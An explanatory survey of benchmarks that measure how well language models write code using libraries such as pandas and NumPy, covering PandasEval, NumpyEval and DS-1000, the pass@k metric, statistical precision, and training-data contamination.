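# Benchmarks for API-related code generation on public and private libraries

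## What these benchmarks test and how a score is computed

Benchmarks for API-related code generation measure how well a language model writes programs that use a software library. A language model is a system that learns from a large body of text and code to produce more of it. A library is ready-made code that programmers use in their own programs instead of writing it themselves. Most everyday programming uses libraries. Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *CERT* that more than 40% of questions tagged "Python" on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, were also tagged with at least one library. A model that writes good algorithms but gets library calls wrong is of limited use to the people asking those questions.

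### A short example

pandas is a Python library for working with tables. The program below builds a table of three cities, with populations in millions, and sorts it from largest to smallest.

```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.DataFrame({"city": ["Oslo", "Cairo", "Rome"],
                   "population": [0.7, 10.2, 2.8]})
result = df.sort_values(by="population", ascending=False)
```

Here `sort_values` is an API (application programming interface), meaning a function, class or method that a library offers to other programs. Many programmers use the term for everything a library offers, but the benchmark papers mostly use it for a single item. The last line of the program is an API call, which invokes the API with two arguments, a column name and the value `False`.

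An API's signature consists of its name and its parameters, including their order, their defaults and which are required. In the official pandas documentation, the signature of `sort_values` begins `sort_values(by, *, axis=0, ascending=True`. `by` has no default, so every call must supply it. A call that leaves out `ascending` uses the default, `True`, and sorts from smallest to largest. The bare star means that a call must pass everything after it by name, so `sort_values("population", ascending=False)` works and `sort_values("population", False)` raises an error.

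Programmers look up such rules in the library's documentation. For each API, the documentation typically gives the name, signature, description, parameter notes, related APIs and a few usage examples (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models*).

### What can go wrong in a call

A model asked to write the last line of that program might produce `df.sort_index()`, which is a real pandas API but sorts by row label. Or it might produce `df.sort_by("population")`, which looks plausible but does not exist, or `df.sort_values(ascending=False)`, which uses the right API but omits the required argument. A task can therefore test whether a model chooses the right API, knows which APIs exist, and passes valid arguments, and a model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

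Some studies test the abilities separately. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He et al., 2025) hides either the method name or the arguments in real Python and Java code and has three coding models fill the gap. It sorts 6,701 hand-labelled errors into four kinds: a real API that does not suit the purpose, an invented API or parameter, a missing item, and an unnecessary one. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) has separate tasks for completing a call in existing code, naming an API from a description, and writing out a signature from memory.

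The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked without tools. Their most common error was choosing a real API from the same library that was wrong for the task. They invented names less often. An automatic check that looks up names in the library would therefore catch `sort_by`, which is invented, but miss `sort_index`, which is a real name.

Longer tasks also require several calls that fit together. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a function has to multiply every element of an array by a number using ndonnx, a library for array computations. The library's `multiply` requires at least one input to be an ndonnx array, so the program has to convert the data with `asarray` first. The model tested, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, had the documentation of both APIs in its prompt (the text given to the model), and each API was easy enough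 to use alone. But the model missed the dependence between them and called `multiply` on the raw input, which crashed the program.

### Why private libraries need stand-ins

pandas is a public library: its code and countless examples of its use are openly available, so a model has probably met them in training. Many companies also keep private libraries, which they use only internally, partly for security and partly to protect trade secrets. Models have not seen these in training. Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, showed how much this can matter by taking 101 pandas problems and renaming the library and its APIs, so that pandas became "monkey" and `isin` became `iscontain`. The share of answers that were correct fell from 18.88% to 1.47% for Codex 12B, an OpenAI coding model of the time, although the problems were otherwise the same.

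A human programmer couldn't have guessed the new names either, but would read the documentation on joining a company, so it is more informative to test a model with documentation in its prompt. Researchers supply it in two main ways. In an oracle setting, the prompt contains the documentation of exactly the APIs that the task requires. With retrieval, a program searches the library's documentation and adds what it finds to the prompt, which may not include the right APIs. The oracle setting is unrealistic because someone must already know which APIs the task requires, but it removes search errors from the result.

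Putting a private library in a shared benchmark makes the library public. Zan and colleagues list further difficulties in their 2023 paper. The library must be absent from the models' training data and have sound code and good documentation, and someone must write problems of varying difficulty with thorough tests. Benchmark authors therefore use stand-ins, either a public library released too recently for the models to have learned it or a familiar library with its names changed.

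A new public library can stand in for a private one only until models are trained on it. TorchData, a library for building data pipelines, served this purpose in 2022, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it was released well before most modern models' training cutoffs. Researchers call it contamination when benchmark tasks, or the library they test, appear in a model's training data. Contamination can raise a score even if the model is no better at learning an unfamiliar library, and outsiders often cannot check for it because they cannot see the training data.

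### The parts of a task

A typical task consists of a context, target code, and tests. The model receives the context, which is usually an import statement, a comment describing the problem, and either some variables or the first line of a function. The target code, or reference solution, is a correct answer written for the benchmark, and the model does not see it. The tests check what the generated code does. PandasEval, a set of pandas problems that Zan and colleagues introduced in 2022, has this format, and most later benchmarks keep some version of it.

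The sorting program is easy to turn into a task. The context would be everything before the last line, followed by a comment such as "sort the cities from largest to smallest population" and the unfinished line `result =`. The target code would be the call to `sort_values`. A test would run the completed program and check that `result` lists Cairo, then Rome, then Oslo. If the context ended with an unfinished function instead, the tests could call that function on many tables, so incorrect code would be less likely to pass by chance.

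The required API in this example is `sort_values`, because the reference solution uses it and the task is meant to test it. How a benchmark author treats an answer that never calls it depends on the scoring method.

### Three ways to judge an answer

String-based scoring compares the text of the generated code with the text of the reference solution. The strictest version is exact match, which may cover the whole answer or only a part of it: Cipollone and colleagues apply it to the API's name alone when they test the choice of API. Looser versions give partial credit. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. CodeBLEU adapts it to programs, and *CodeForge-MA* (2026) gives it as a weighted sum:

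CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_w + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

The four weights add up to 1, and none of the four terms requires running the code. BLEU_w is BLEU with extra weight on the programming language's keywords. Match_ast compares the grammatical structure of the two programs, and Match_df compares how values pass from one variable to another.

Call checks examine the API call itself. Some check whether the API exists and whether the arguments fit its signature. CloudAPIBench, a benchmark from *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), does this with an empty function that has the same signature as the documented API. The call counts as valid if its arguments fit the empty function, and the real API never runs. Such a check would reject `sort_values(ascending=False)`, which lacks `by`, but would accept `sort_values(by="city")` even if the task required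 sorting by a different column. Other call checks monitor the program while it runs, as *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does to verify that an answer invokes the required API.

Execution-based scoring runs the generated code and checks what it does. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They reasoned that many different programs can do the same job, so comparing code with one reference text cannot account for all of them. Perhaps the most convincing reason, they wrote, is that human developers also judge code by tests. Because generated code can do damage, they ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the host computer and the network.

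Because a model can solve a problem in any way, it may pass a test with a bypass, an answer that produces the right result without the required API. For example, it could sort the cities with a hand-written loop instead of calling `sort_values`. Zhang and colleagues found bypasses among the answers that models gave without any documentation, so a score above zero on an unfamiliar library does not by itself mean that the model can use the library.

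### From answers to a score

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can give a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The standard measure that takes account of this is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes all of a task's tests, averaged over tasks. One could simply draw k answers per task and see whether any passes, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the number c that pass, and calculate for each task:

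pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all picks of k answers that contain only wrong answers, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one correct answer. If fewer than k answers are wrong, every pick includes a correct one and pass@k is 1.

Suppose a task has n = 10 answers, of which c = 3 pass. For k = 1, 7/10 of the possible picks are wrong, so pass@1 is 30%, the share of correct answers. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible picks, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only wrong answers. That is 1/12 of the picks, so pass@5 is 91.7%. If the benchmark had one other task and all ten answers to it failed, that task would score zero at every k, and the benchmark's averages would be 15% for pass@1 and 45.8% for pass@5.

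Chen and colleagues show that treating the observed success rate as the true chance of success gives scores that are too low on average for k above 1. Here, that method would use 30% as the true chance and calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83.2%.

The jump from 30% to 91.7% comes entirely from the larger k. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of having someone who already has the tests pick the best of k answers. Pass@1 describes the situation of a programmer who sees a single suggestion. A high pass@100 is relevant to someone who can generate a hundred answers and reliably check them.

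Scores with the same k can still come from different procedures. One difference is temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Zan and colleagues tried ten temperatures on PandasEval and reported the best result, while Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers at one fixed temperature. Liu and colleagues took one answer per task with no randomness. All three groups report pass@1, so a gap of a few points between papers may reflect these choices as much as differences between the models.

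Zhang and colleagues also report exec@k, which uses the same formula but counts an answer as successful if it runs on the test inputs without an error, whatever it returns. The call `df.sort_values(by="population")` would count towards exec@k but not pass@k, because it runs but sorts in the wrong order. If three of ten answers pass, four run but return something wrong, and three crash, then pass@1 is 30% and exec@1 is 70%. The difference is the share of answers that run but do the wrong thing. For a library that a model has never seen, this helps separate invalid calls from valid calls that don't solve the problem.

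### How precise a score is

Writing good tasks by hand is slow, and several of these benchmarks are small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The score is then an estimate, and its standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the score on the whole pool. With one answer per task, each right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N), where s is the score and N the number of tasks. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a score of 30% this gives:

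| Number of tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 17.3% to 42.7% |
| 101 | 4.6 points | 21.1% to 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 27.2% to 32.8% |

PandasEval has 101 tasks, and some private-library benchmarks have 50. A model that scores 30% on 50 tasks might solve about 17% of the wider pool of tasks, or it might solve 40%.

Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that with 100 tasks the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely at the extremes. If a model solves none of 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0% to about 7%. This matters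 for unfamiliar libraries, where scores near zero are common.

Sampling more answers per task reduces the noise from the model's randomness, but the benchmark still contains the same 50 tasks, which may happen to be easy or hard. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly from easy to hard, sampling ten answers per task instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by 60%, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

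A comparison of two models on the same tasks is more precise if it uses the difference on each task, because models tend to fail the same tasks. Suppose two models both score around 30% on 101 tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Miller's formula then gives a standard error of 4.6 points for the difference, instead of 6.4 if the pairing is ignored. A lead of less than about nine points could still easily be due to chance.

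The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks on the same API or library often are not. A model that has misunderstood one API may fail every task that requires it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems made from templates. For sets of 100 problems, the spread of a model's score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all of them came from ten templates. The size of the effect on API benchmarks depends on how alike the tasks on one API are, but it can make a benchmark with many tasks and few APIs less precise than its number of tasks suggests. Liu and colleagues allow for this in NovelAPIBench, whose main version has 1,670 tasks on 856 APIs, by resampling whole APIs rather than single tasks when they calculate their intervals.

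## PandasEval and NumpyEval: Stack Overflow questions turned into tests

PandasEval and NumpyEval are sets of 101 Python problems each. Zan and colleagues published them in 2022 with CERT, their method for training a model to use a particular library. PandasEval covers pandas, and NumpyEval covers NumPy, another widely used public library, for calculations on arrays of numbers. Earlier benchmarks such as HumanEval mainly tested code that needs no outside library.

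### From a post to a problem

To find problems that real programmers had run into, Zan and colleagues searched Stack Overflow for posts tagged with the library's name. They selected posts with many votes and an accepted answer, which is one the asker has marked as the solution. They then rewrote each question by hand as a context and its accepted answer as target code, clarifying descriptions and correcting code where necessary but otherwise staying as close to the original post as they could. Finally, two programmers with more than three years' experience of the library wrote code from the same contexts the model would receive and checked the quality of the problems.

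A post with many votes usually answers a question many people have had, so the sets probably contain few obscure APIs. The solutions are also short. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Data Science Agents*, reused all 202 problems in DSEval, a benchmark for systems that use a language model to write and run data analysis code. They rated difficulty by counting the function calls, expressions, conditions and loops in each reference solution. The Stack Overflow problems averaged 16.1, the lowest of DSEval's four parts, while problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, averaged 56.0.

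### A snippet and a function

Some of the problems are snippets, in which the model has to give a variable the right value. One from NumpyEval asks for a column of numbers to be turned into a flat array. With the comment reworded, it looks like this:

```python
import numpy as np
x = np.array([[1], [2], [3]])
# change the shape from (N, 1) to (N,)
out = x.reshape(3,)
```

The last line contains the reference solution. `x` has three rows and one column, and `reshape(3,)` turns it into a plain sequence of three numbers. A single test checks the value of `out`.

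The comment specifies a conversion that works for any length N, but the reference solution uses `reshape(3,)`, which works only for three elements and raises an error on an array of four. `reshape(-1)` works for any length. Both pass the test because it uses only the array in the prompt. The hardcoded result `out = np.array([1, 2, 3])` would presumably pass too.

Other problems ask for a whole function. In one from PandasEval, the function has to normalise a table by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Here is the reference solution, with new comments:

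```python
import pandas as pd

def normalize(df):
    # the calculation for one column
    func_ = lambda x: (x - x.mean()) / x.std()
    # apply it to every column except the last
    df.iloc[:, 0:-1] = df.iloc[:, 0:-1].apply(func_, axis=0)
    return df
```

Each function problem has 20 test cases, so a model cannot pass by hard-coding one result. The tests can also catch fairly subtle mistakes. For example, pandas' `std` divides by n − 1 by default, while NumPy's divides by n, so an answer that uses NumPy's default would return different numbers.

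The description of this problem mistakenly has `0,-1` where the solution has `0:-1`. `iloc` selects rows and columns by position, and `0:-1` selects every column except the last. With the comma, `iloc` gets three positions for a two-dimensional table, and pandas raises an error. Even if a model detects the mistake, the intended columns are unclear, and it could reasonably normalise only the first and last. The error remained after the two programmers' check, even though Zan and colleagues chose the problem as one of the two examples in their paper.

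Other problem descriptions are probably unclear too. Zhang and colleagues clarified ambiguous requests by hand before reusing the problems in DSEval, so scores on their version are not directly comparable with scores on the original sets.

Functions make up 64% of PandasEval but only 30% of NumpyEval. The remaining problems have one test each, so the average is about 13 tests per problem in PandasEval and 7 in NumpyEval. NumpyEval's average is close to HumanEval's 7.7, but about 70 of the 101 NumpyEval problems have only one test.

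### What the tests leave unchecked

The scorer doesn't check whether an answer calls a pandas or NumPy API, let alone the one in the reference solution. For the snippet above, `x.reshape(3,)`, `x.flatten()` and `x[:, 0]` all pass because they produce the right array, and so does code that flattens the array without calling a NumPy function.

This is probably a smaller issue in PandasEval, because its function problems typically start from a pandas table, which is awkward to manipulate without calling pandas. A NumpyEval snippet with three visible numbers is much easier to solve in plain Python.

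Tests of the result also don't measure how well an answer uses the library. The `normalize` function above overwrites the original values in the caller's table. A version that worked on a copy would return the same values, so a test that checks only the returned table would accept both. DSEval therefore checks for unwanted changes to the user's data. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026), which concerns a library for large scientific computations, argues more broadly that for library code "passing tests is necessary but not sufficient". An expert would also care whether the program handles errors properly and uses the library efficiently and in the usual way.

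### Whether models had already seen the problems

Zan and colleagues trained their models on code from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their projects. They took the benchmark problems from Stack Overflow instead and reworded them, which they concluded could "ensure they are unseen by the pre-trained models".

That was doubtful even in 2022. Programmers often paste Stack Overflow answers, especially popular ones, into their own projects. The researchers' own model, PyCodeGPT, was also built on GPT-Neo, which was trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes posts from Stack Overflow's parent network, Stack Exchange. Rewording makes it harder for a model to match a problem word for word, but Zan and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose of each post, so the call in the accepted answer usually still solves the problem. DS-1000, a later benchmark that also draws on Stack Overflow,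 uses problems altered so that a memorised answer would fail.

For a public library, it is only partly a flaw if the model has seen the source posts during training. Pandas programmers have read Stack Overflow too, and remembering that `reshape` can flatten an array is part of the skill being tested. It is much worse if the training data contain the benchmark itself, with its solutions.

That risk has grown since publication. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the original public repository dates from March 2022 and was last updated in June 2023. DSEval's repository holds a second public copy. Its file listing on uithub shows a separate file for each of the 202 problems, and DSEval's format puts the request and a reference solution in the same file. Anyone who has since trained a model on GitHub code could easily have included both copies.

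The best evidence that this happened comes from MonkeyEval, the renamed copy of PandasEval. Zan and colleagues measured only 1.47% for Codex 12B on it, but *EVOR* (2024) reports that CodeLlama, a coding model Meta released in 2023, solved 80.2% without any extra information about the library. The EVOR researchers suspect that CodeLlama's training data included the benchmark, which had been on GitHub since 2022. They did not inspect the training data, but it is hard to see how else a model could know the new names. If they are right, CodeLlama had probably seen PandasEval too, since it had been public for longer.

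### The first results

CERT consists of two models. One writes a sketch of the program with placeholders for constants such as numbers and column names, and the other uses the sketch to write the full program. For each library, Zan and colleagues trained both models on files that use it, about 0.61 million for pandas and 2.62 million for NumPy.

They sampled 200 answers per problem, or 20,200 programs for each model on each set. The table gives their main results in percent. The number after each model's name is its parameter count in millions (M) or billions (B). Parameters are the values that training adjusts.

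| Model | PandasEval pass@1 | PandasEval pass@100 | NumpyEval pass@1 | NumpyEval pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCodeGPT 110M | 12.75 | 59.65 | 18.04 | 63.37 |
| The same, with extra training on library files | 19.80 | 60.04 | 20.50 | 56.06 |
| PyCodeGPT with CERT | 28.42 | 60.96 | 31.47 | 66.41 |
| GPT-3 175B | 12.97 | 25.43 | 16.25 | 27.38 |
| Codex 12B | 18.88 | 64.37 | 34.42 | 71.74 |

CERT raised PyCodeGPT's pass@1 by 15.67 points on PandasEval and 13.43 on NumpyEval. Further training on the same library files without sketches (second row) accounts for about 7 of those points on PandasEval but only 2.5 on NumpyEval.

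Pass@100 on PandasEval rose only from 59.65% to 60.96%, about one extra problem out of 101. Given a hundred attempts, PyCodeGPT could already solve most of the problems it could solve with CERT, so CERT mainly made correct answers more frequent.

The comparison with Codex is a good argument for testing library use separately. Codex 12B solved 28.81% of HumanEval at pass@1, while PyCodeGPT solved only 8.33%. Yet with CERT, PyCodeGPT beat Codex by 9.5 points on PandasEval, despite being about a hundred times smaller. Codex scored slightly higher on NumpyEval.

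These scores somewhat overstate performance because Zan and colleagues reported the best of ten temperatures, and so used the benchmark problems themselves to choose the setting. A user with a new problem would have to choose the temperature beforehand. The highest of ten noisy scores also tends to be high partly by chance.

The researchers also divided each set into four groups by the number of APIs in the reference solution. CERT improved pass@1 in all four, which suggests that the gain did not come only from the simplest problems. But the groups average about 25 problems, so a score of 30% has a standard error of about 9 points, and the size of the gain in any one group is very uncertain.

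### Later scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolCoder*, tested newer models on both sets. They also trained models to search for an API while writing code. When a ToolCoder model is about to choose an API, it writes a short description of what it needs, and a program searches selected websites and inserts the name of a suitable API. Their results, again in percent, include two versions of CERT, each trained for one library:

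| Model | PandasEval pass@1 | PandasEval pass@10 | NumpyEval pass@1 | NumpyEval pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT for pandas | 28.42 | 48.04 | 18.81 | 33.66 |
| CERT for NumPy | 16.03 | 27.72 | 31.47 | 46.42 |
| CodeGen 2B | 30.69 | 42.57 | 29.10 | 53.46 |
| ToolCoder 2B | 31.68 | 47.52 | 41.58 | 55.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.09 | 33.16 | 58.41 | 66.21 |

Training CERT on one library helped little with the other. The pandas version scored 28.42% on PandasEval, but on NumpyEval it beat plain PyCodeGPT by less than a point. The NumPy version likewise did little better on PandasEval. The two benchmarks therefore measure knowledge of a particular library as well as general coding ability.

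ToolCoder 2B, which started from CodeGen 2B, gained 12.5 points on NumpyEval but only one point, or one problem, on PandasEval. The smaller, 350-million-parameter version scored 35.64% on NumpyEval with search and 33.76% when the researchers turned search off and had the model suggest the API itself. The original CodeGen model scored 18.51%, so most of the gain came from training, perhaps because the model had learned to describe the required function before naming an API.

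The ToolCoder paper also reports that more than 26% of the code generated by CodeGen 2B used a wrong API. In one case, the model invented a NumPy function called `count`. In another, it called pandas' `sum` on a whole table, which returns a total for each column, when the task required a single number. About 70% of CodeGen 2B's answers failed, so many failures probably had another cause, such as a wrong argument or a misread description, but pass@1 counts all failures the same way.

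GPT-3.5 was by far the best model on NumpyEval, but on PandasEval it was no better than the much smaller CodeGen 2B, and ten attempts helped it very little. The form of the problems may explain this. Snippets make up 36% of PandasEval and 70% of NumpyEval, and GPT-3.5's pass@10 scores were 33% and 66%, roughly what a model would score if it solved nearly all the snippets and hardly any of the functions. GPT-3.5 is a chat model and may have had trouble continuing a half-written function with the right indentation. If so, its PandasEval score reflects formatting more than knowledge of pandas. The totals alone can't confirm this, but they are a reason not to treat 30.09% as a measure of how well GPT-3.5 knew the library.

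Small differences in the table, such as ToolCoder's lead of 3.26 points over CERT on PandasEval, could also easily be due to chance or to differences in procedure. The CERT scores for each version's own library are identical to those that Zan and colleagues published, which suggests that they come from that earlier paper, which used 200 samples and the best of ten temperatures. The ToolCoder researchers sampled ten answers at a single temperature of 0.8 and averaged three runs.

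Scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on PandasEval and NumpyEval are hard to find, because researchers have largely moved on to other tests. For private libraries, *Learning from Execution* (2026) uses NdonnxEval and NumbaEval, whose tasks need more than four APIs on average. For public libraries, *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) has 388 NumPy tasks and 317 pandas tasks, and measures the programs' speed as well as their correctness. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate of 16 models on the NumPy tasks, at 76.8%, while Kimi-K2.5 solved fewer than half. Tests on familiar libraries can therefore still separate recent models if the tasks are hard enough.

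PandasEval and NumpyEval probably no longer separate models reliably. They clearly separated the models of 2022 and 2023, whose pass@1 scores ranged from 0% to 58%, but the problems are short and the solutions have been public for more than four years. Current models may well score around 90%. At that level, the standard error on 101 problems is about 3 points, and a handful of faulty descriptions could affect the scores as much as any real difference between two models.

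## DS-1000: output tests combined with rules about which calls may appear

PandasEval and NumpyEval accept any answer that produces the right output, which can be too lenient. If a programmer asks how to avoid a slow loop, an answer that contains the loop does not help, even if it returns the right table. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines output tests with rules about which APIs and keywords an answer must or must not contain. It has 1,000 data science tasks for seven public Python libraries. About half of the tasks are for pandas or NumPy, and the rest are for SciPy (scientific calculations), scikit-learn (machine learning), Matplotlib (charts), and TensorFlow and PyTorch (neural networks).

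### From 451 posts to 1,000 tasks

Five of the researchers built the benchmark in five stages, which took about 1,200 hours. They began with popular Stack Overflow posts that had at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer. From a sample of 4,500, they selected 451 posts that were useful, clear, hard for a model and possible to check automatically. They rejected many of the others because they asked for an explanation instead of code.

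In the second stage, the researchers turned each post into a runnable task. They added import statements and variables, made vague requests specific, and based the reference solution on the most popular replies. Those replies were sometimes wrong. One user wanted column names that contain "spike" but are not exactly "spike", and the top-voted reply left out the second condition. The researchers corrected the solution and added a test for it.

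They wrote the tests and rules in the third stage. In the fourth, they altered many of the tasks so that a model could not pass by reproducing a memorized Stack Overflow answer. This added 152 reworded tasks, 235 with a small change of meaning and 162 made harder, which brought the total to 1,000. Because several tasks can come from one post, a DS-1000 score is somewhat less precise than a score on 1,000 independent tasks.

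At least three people reviewed each task. The researchers also tightened the scorer until it rejected a set of programs they knew were wrong, including solutions to a different version of the same task.

DS-1000 also fixes the library versions, because a line of code can work in one version and crash in another. It uses the latest versions that ran on Python 3.7.10, including pandas 1.3.5 and NumPy 1.21.6. This keeps scores comparable over the years, but newer models can lose points for using newer features. For example, an answer that calls `DataFrame.map`, which was introduced in pandas 2.1, would crash on pandas 1.3.5.

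### How the scorer checks an answer

The scorer first runs the answer on the test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. An exact comparison would reject many correct programs, so the comparison varies by task. Some tests allow for rounding errors. For charts, the scorer compares the image with the reference image and, if they differ, checks the chart for the properties the task asked for, such as blue dashed grid lines.

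One NumPy task asks for random numbers from a particular distribution, so two correct programs will return different numbers. The scorer generates 10,000 numbers with each program and applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test compares the share of each sample that lies below a given value and finds the largest gap between the two shares across all values. The answer passes if this gap is at most 0.1.

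For 19.4% of the tasks, the answer must also satisfy a rule about which APIs or keywords may appear. The scorer checks this by searching the program's syntax tree, a representation of its grammatical structure. Rules are most common for NumPy, where they apply to 36.4% of tasks, compared with 12% for pandas and none for Matplotlib.

A SciPy task shows why a rule can be useful. The task is to remove the diagonal from a sparse matrix, which saves memory by storing only the non-zero values. A program could convert the matrix to an ordinary array, set the diagonal to zero and convert it back. The output would be right, but for a large matrix the ordinary array might not fit in memory. The person who posted the question had asked how to avoid this conversion, so the scorer rejects any answer that uses `.toarray()`, `.todense()` or similar calls.

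### A loop with the right output

Another task starts with a table that has two columns, A and B. The answer has to add the inverse of each column under the names `inv_A` and `inv_B`. Both of these programs do that:

```python
import pandas as pd
df = pd.DataFrame({"A": [1, 2, 3], "B": [4, 5, 6]})

# with a loop
result = df.copy()
for name in df.columns:
    result["inv_" + name] = 1 / df[name]

# without a loop
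result = df.join((1 / df).add_prefix("inv_"))
```

Both programs produce the same four columns, and `inv_A` contains 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so both pass the output test. The scorer then looks for a for-loop and rejects the first program because it contains one.

Lai and colleagues justify the rule by efficiency. That argument is weak for this loop, which runs only once per column and leaves the division to pandas, though it would be much stronger for a loop over a million rows. But the user says in the post that a loop would work and asks for a neater way, so the first program isn't what they wanted.

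These rules only partly prevent bypasses. A rule that requires a particular API rejects answers that never mention it, but about 80% of the tasks have no rule and accept any code that produces the right output. Searching the program text also doesn't show whether the line containing the API ever ran. NovelAPIBench later addressed this by recording calls while the program runs.

### How often the scorer was wrong

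To check the scorer, Lai and colleagues took ten tasks from each library and sampled 40 answers to each task from OpenAI's Codex-002, the best model they tested. They reviewed all 2,800 answers by hand and found that 1.8% of the answers the scorer had accepted were wrong and 0.5% of those it had rejected were right.

The two kinds of error partly cancel out. Codex-002 scored 43.3% on the whole benchmark. If the same error rates applied there, about 0.8 points of that score would come from wrong answers, and the scorer would have rejected right answers worth about 0.3 points. The corrected score would be 42.8%.

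The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. The scorer accepted at least one wrong answer in 4 of the 70 tasks (5.7%) and rejected at least one right answer in the same number of tasks. With only 70 tasks, these percentages are uncertain, and the Wilson interval for each runs from about 2% to 14%. Lai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that at least one wrong answer was accepted for 60% of the problems in APPS, a large set of competition-style problems. That study used a different model, so the comparison is rough.

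### Why 1.6 tests per task could be enough

DS-1000 averages 1.6 tests per task, compared with 7.7 in HumanEval. But one test can check a lot when the output is a whole table. In the task with the inverses, a single comparison checks four column names and twelve values.

The reference solutions are also short, at 3.6 lines on average, so they have few branches (alternative paths through the program) for a test to miss. *ARBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists a branch coverage of 98% for DS-1000, the same as for HumanEval. The DS-1000 researchers also worked to make the scorer reject known wrong programs, which must have helped.

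It is less clear that so few tests are enough for stronger models. A stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, so fewer can pass the tests, but its remaining mistakes may be subtler. For instance, its code might work on an ordinary table but fail on one with missing values, which one or two tests can easily miss.

At the error rates above, the scorer accepted about 1.4% of Codex-002's wrong answers. Suppose a newer model gets 80% of the tasks right. If the scorer still accepted 1.4% of the wrong answers, only about 0.3% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If it accepted 10% of the wrong answers, about 2.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, and the model's score would be two points too high. That error is small for most purposes, but it could reverse the ranking of two strong models with similar scores.

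### Memorised answers

Lai and colleagues altered their tasks because of an experiment on numpy-100, a collection of 100 short NumPy exercises. GitHub hosts several thousand copies of it with solutions, so training data drawn from GitHub probably contains it many times. They selected 20 exercises, sampled ten answers to each from Codex-002, and repeated the test with altered versions of the exercises.

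One exercise asks for the position of the 100th element in an array of shape (6, 7, 8). A reworded version asks the same question in different words, or requires the answer as a function. A version with a small change of meaning asks for the 99th element instead. A person who could solve the original would find the others just as easy, but Codex-002 did much worse:

| Version of the exercises | Pass@1 |
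|---|---|
| Original | 72.5% |
| Reworded | 50.8% |
| Small change of meaning | 23.6% |

When the meaning of an exercise had been changed, Codex-002 still gave the solution to the original in 36% of cases. This is the most direct evidence of memorisation, since a model might also do worse on reworded exercises for other reasons. Twenty exercises is a small sample, so chance may explain part of the drop after rewording, but it is very unlikely to explain a drop of 49 points.

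The effect was much weaker in DS-1000 itself. Codex-002's score fell from 53.2% to 49.8% on tasks that were reworded and from 47.2% to 38.2% on tasks whose meaning was changed. Lai and colleagues suggest that Codex-002 had memorised some of the Stack Overflow solutions, but that these appear online less often than the numpy-100 solutions.

Altering the tasks offered only temporary protection, because Lai and colleagues published the altered versions together with their solutions.

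### Scores that depend on the prompt format

Codex-002 averaged 43.3%, with scores ranging from 30.1% on pandas to 57.0% on Matplotlib. For this average, the prompt showed the code on both sides of the gap the model had to fill, including a last line such as `print(result)`. When the prompt showed only the text before the gap, the average fell to 39.2%, even though it described the missing code in words.

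Newer models have had more trouble with the format. *DSCodeBench* (Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on DS-1000. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 45.1%, less than two points above Codex-002. Two open-weight families (models anyone can download) had stranger results. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.5% in its 7-billion-parameter version and 32.3% in its 14-billion version. DeepSeek-Coder did worse with 33 billion parameters than with 6.7 billion.

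A score of 0.5% surely understates how well a model with 7 billion parameters can use pandas and NumPy. Ouyang and colleagues report that models often returned nothing, or code that did not fit into the gap. They attribute this to the benchmark's format, but their prompts and settings may also have contributed. Either way, a low score may mostly reflect formatting, as with GPT-3.5 on PandasEval.

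### DSCodeBench: longer programs and 200 inputs

Ouyang and colleagues designed DSCodeBench to correct what they saw as DS-1000's main faults: short solutions, few tests and loosely written descriptions. It has 1,000 tasks and covers the same seven libraries plus seaborn, Keras and LightGBM. The reference solutions average 22.5 lines, and each contains at least three API calls.

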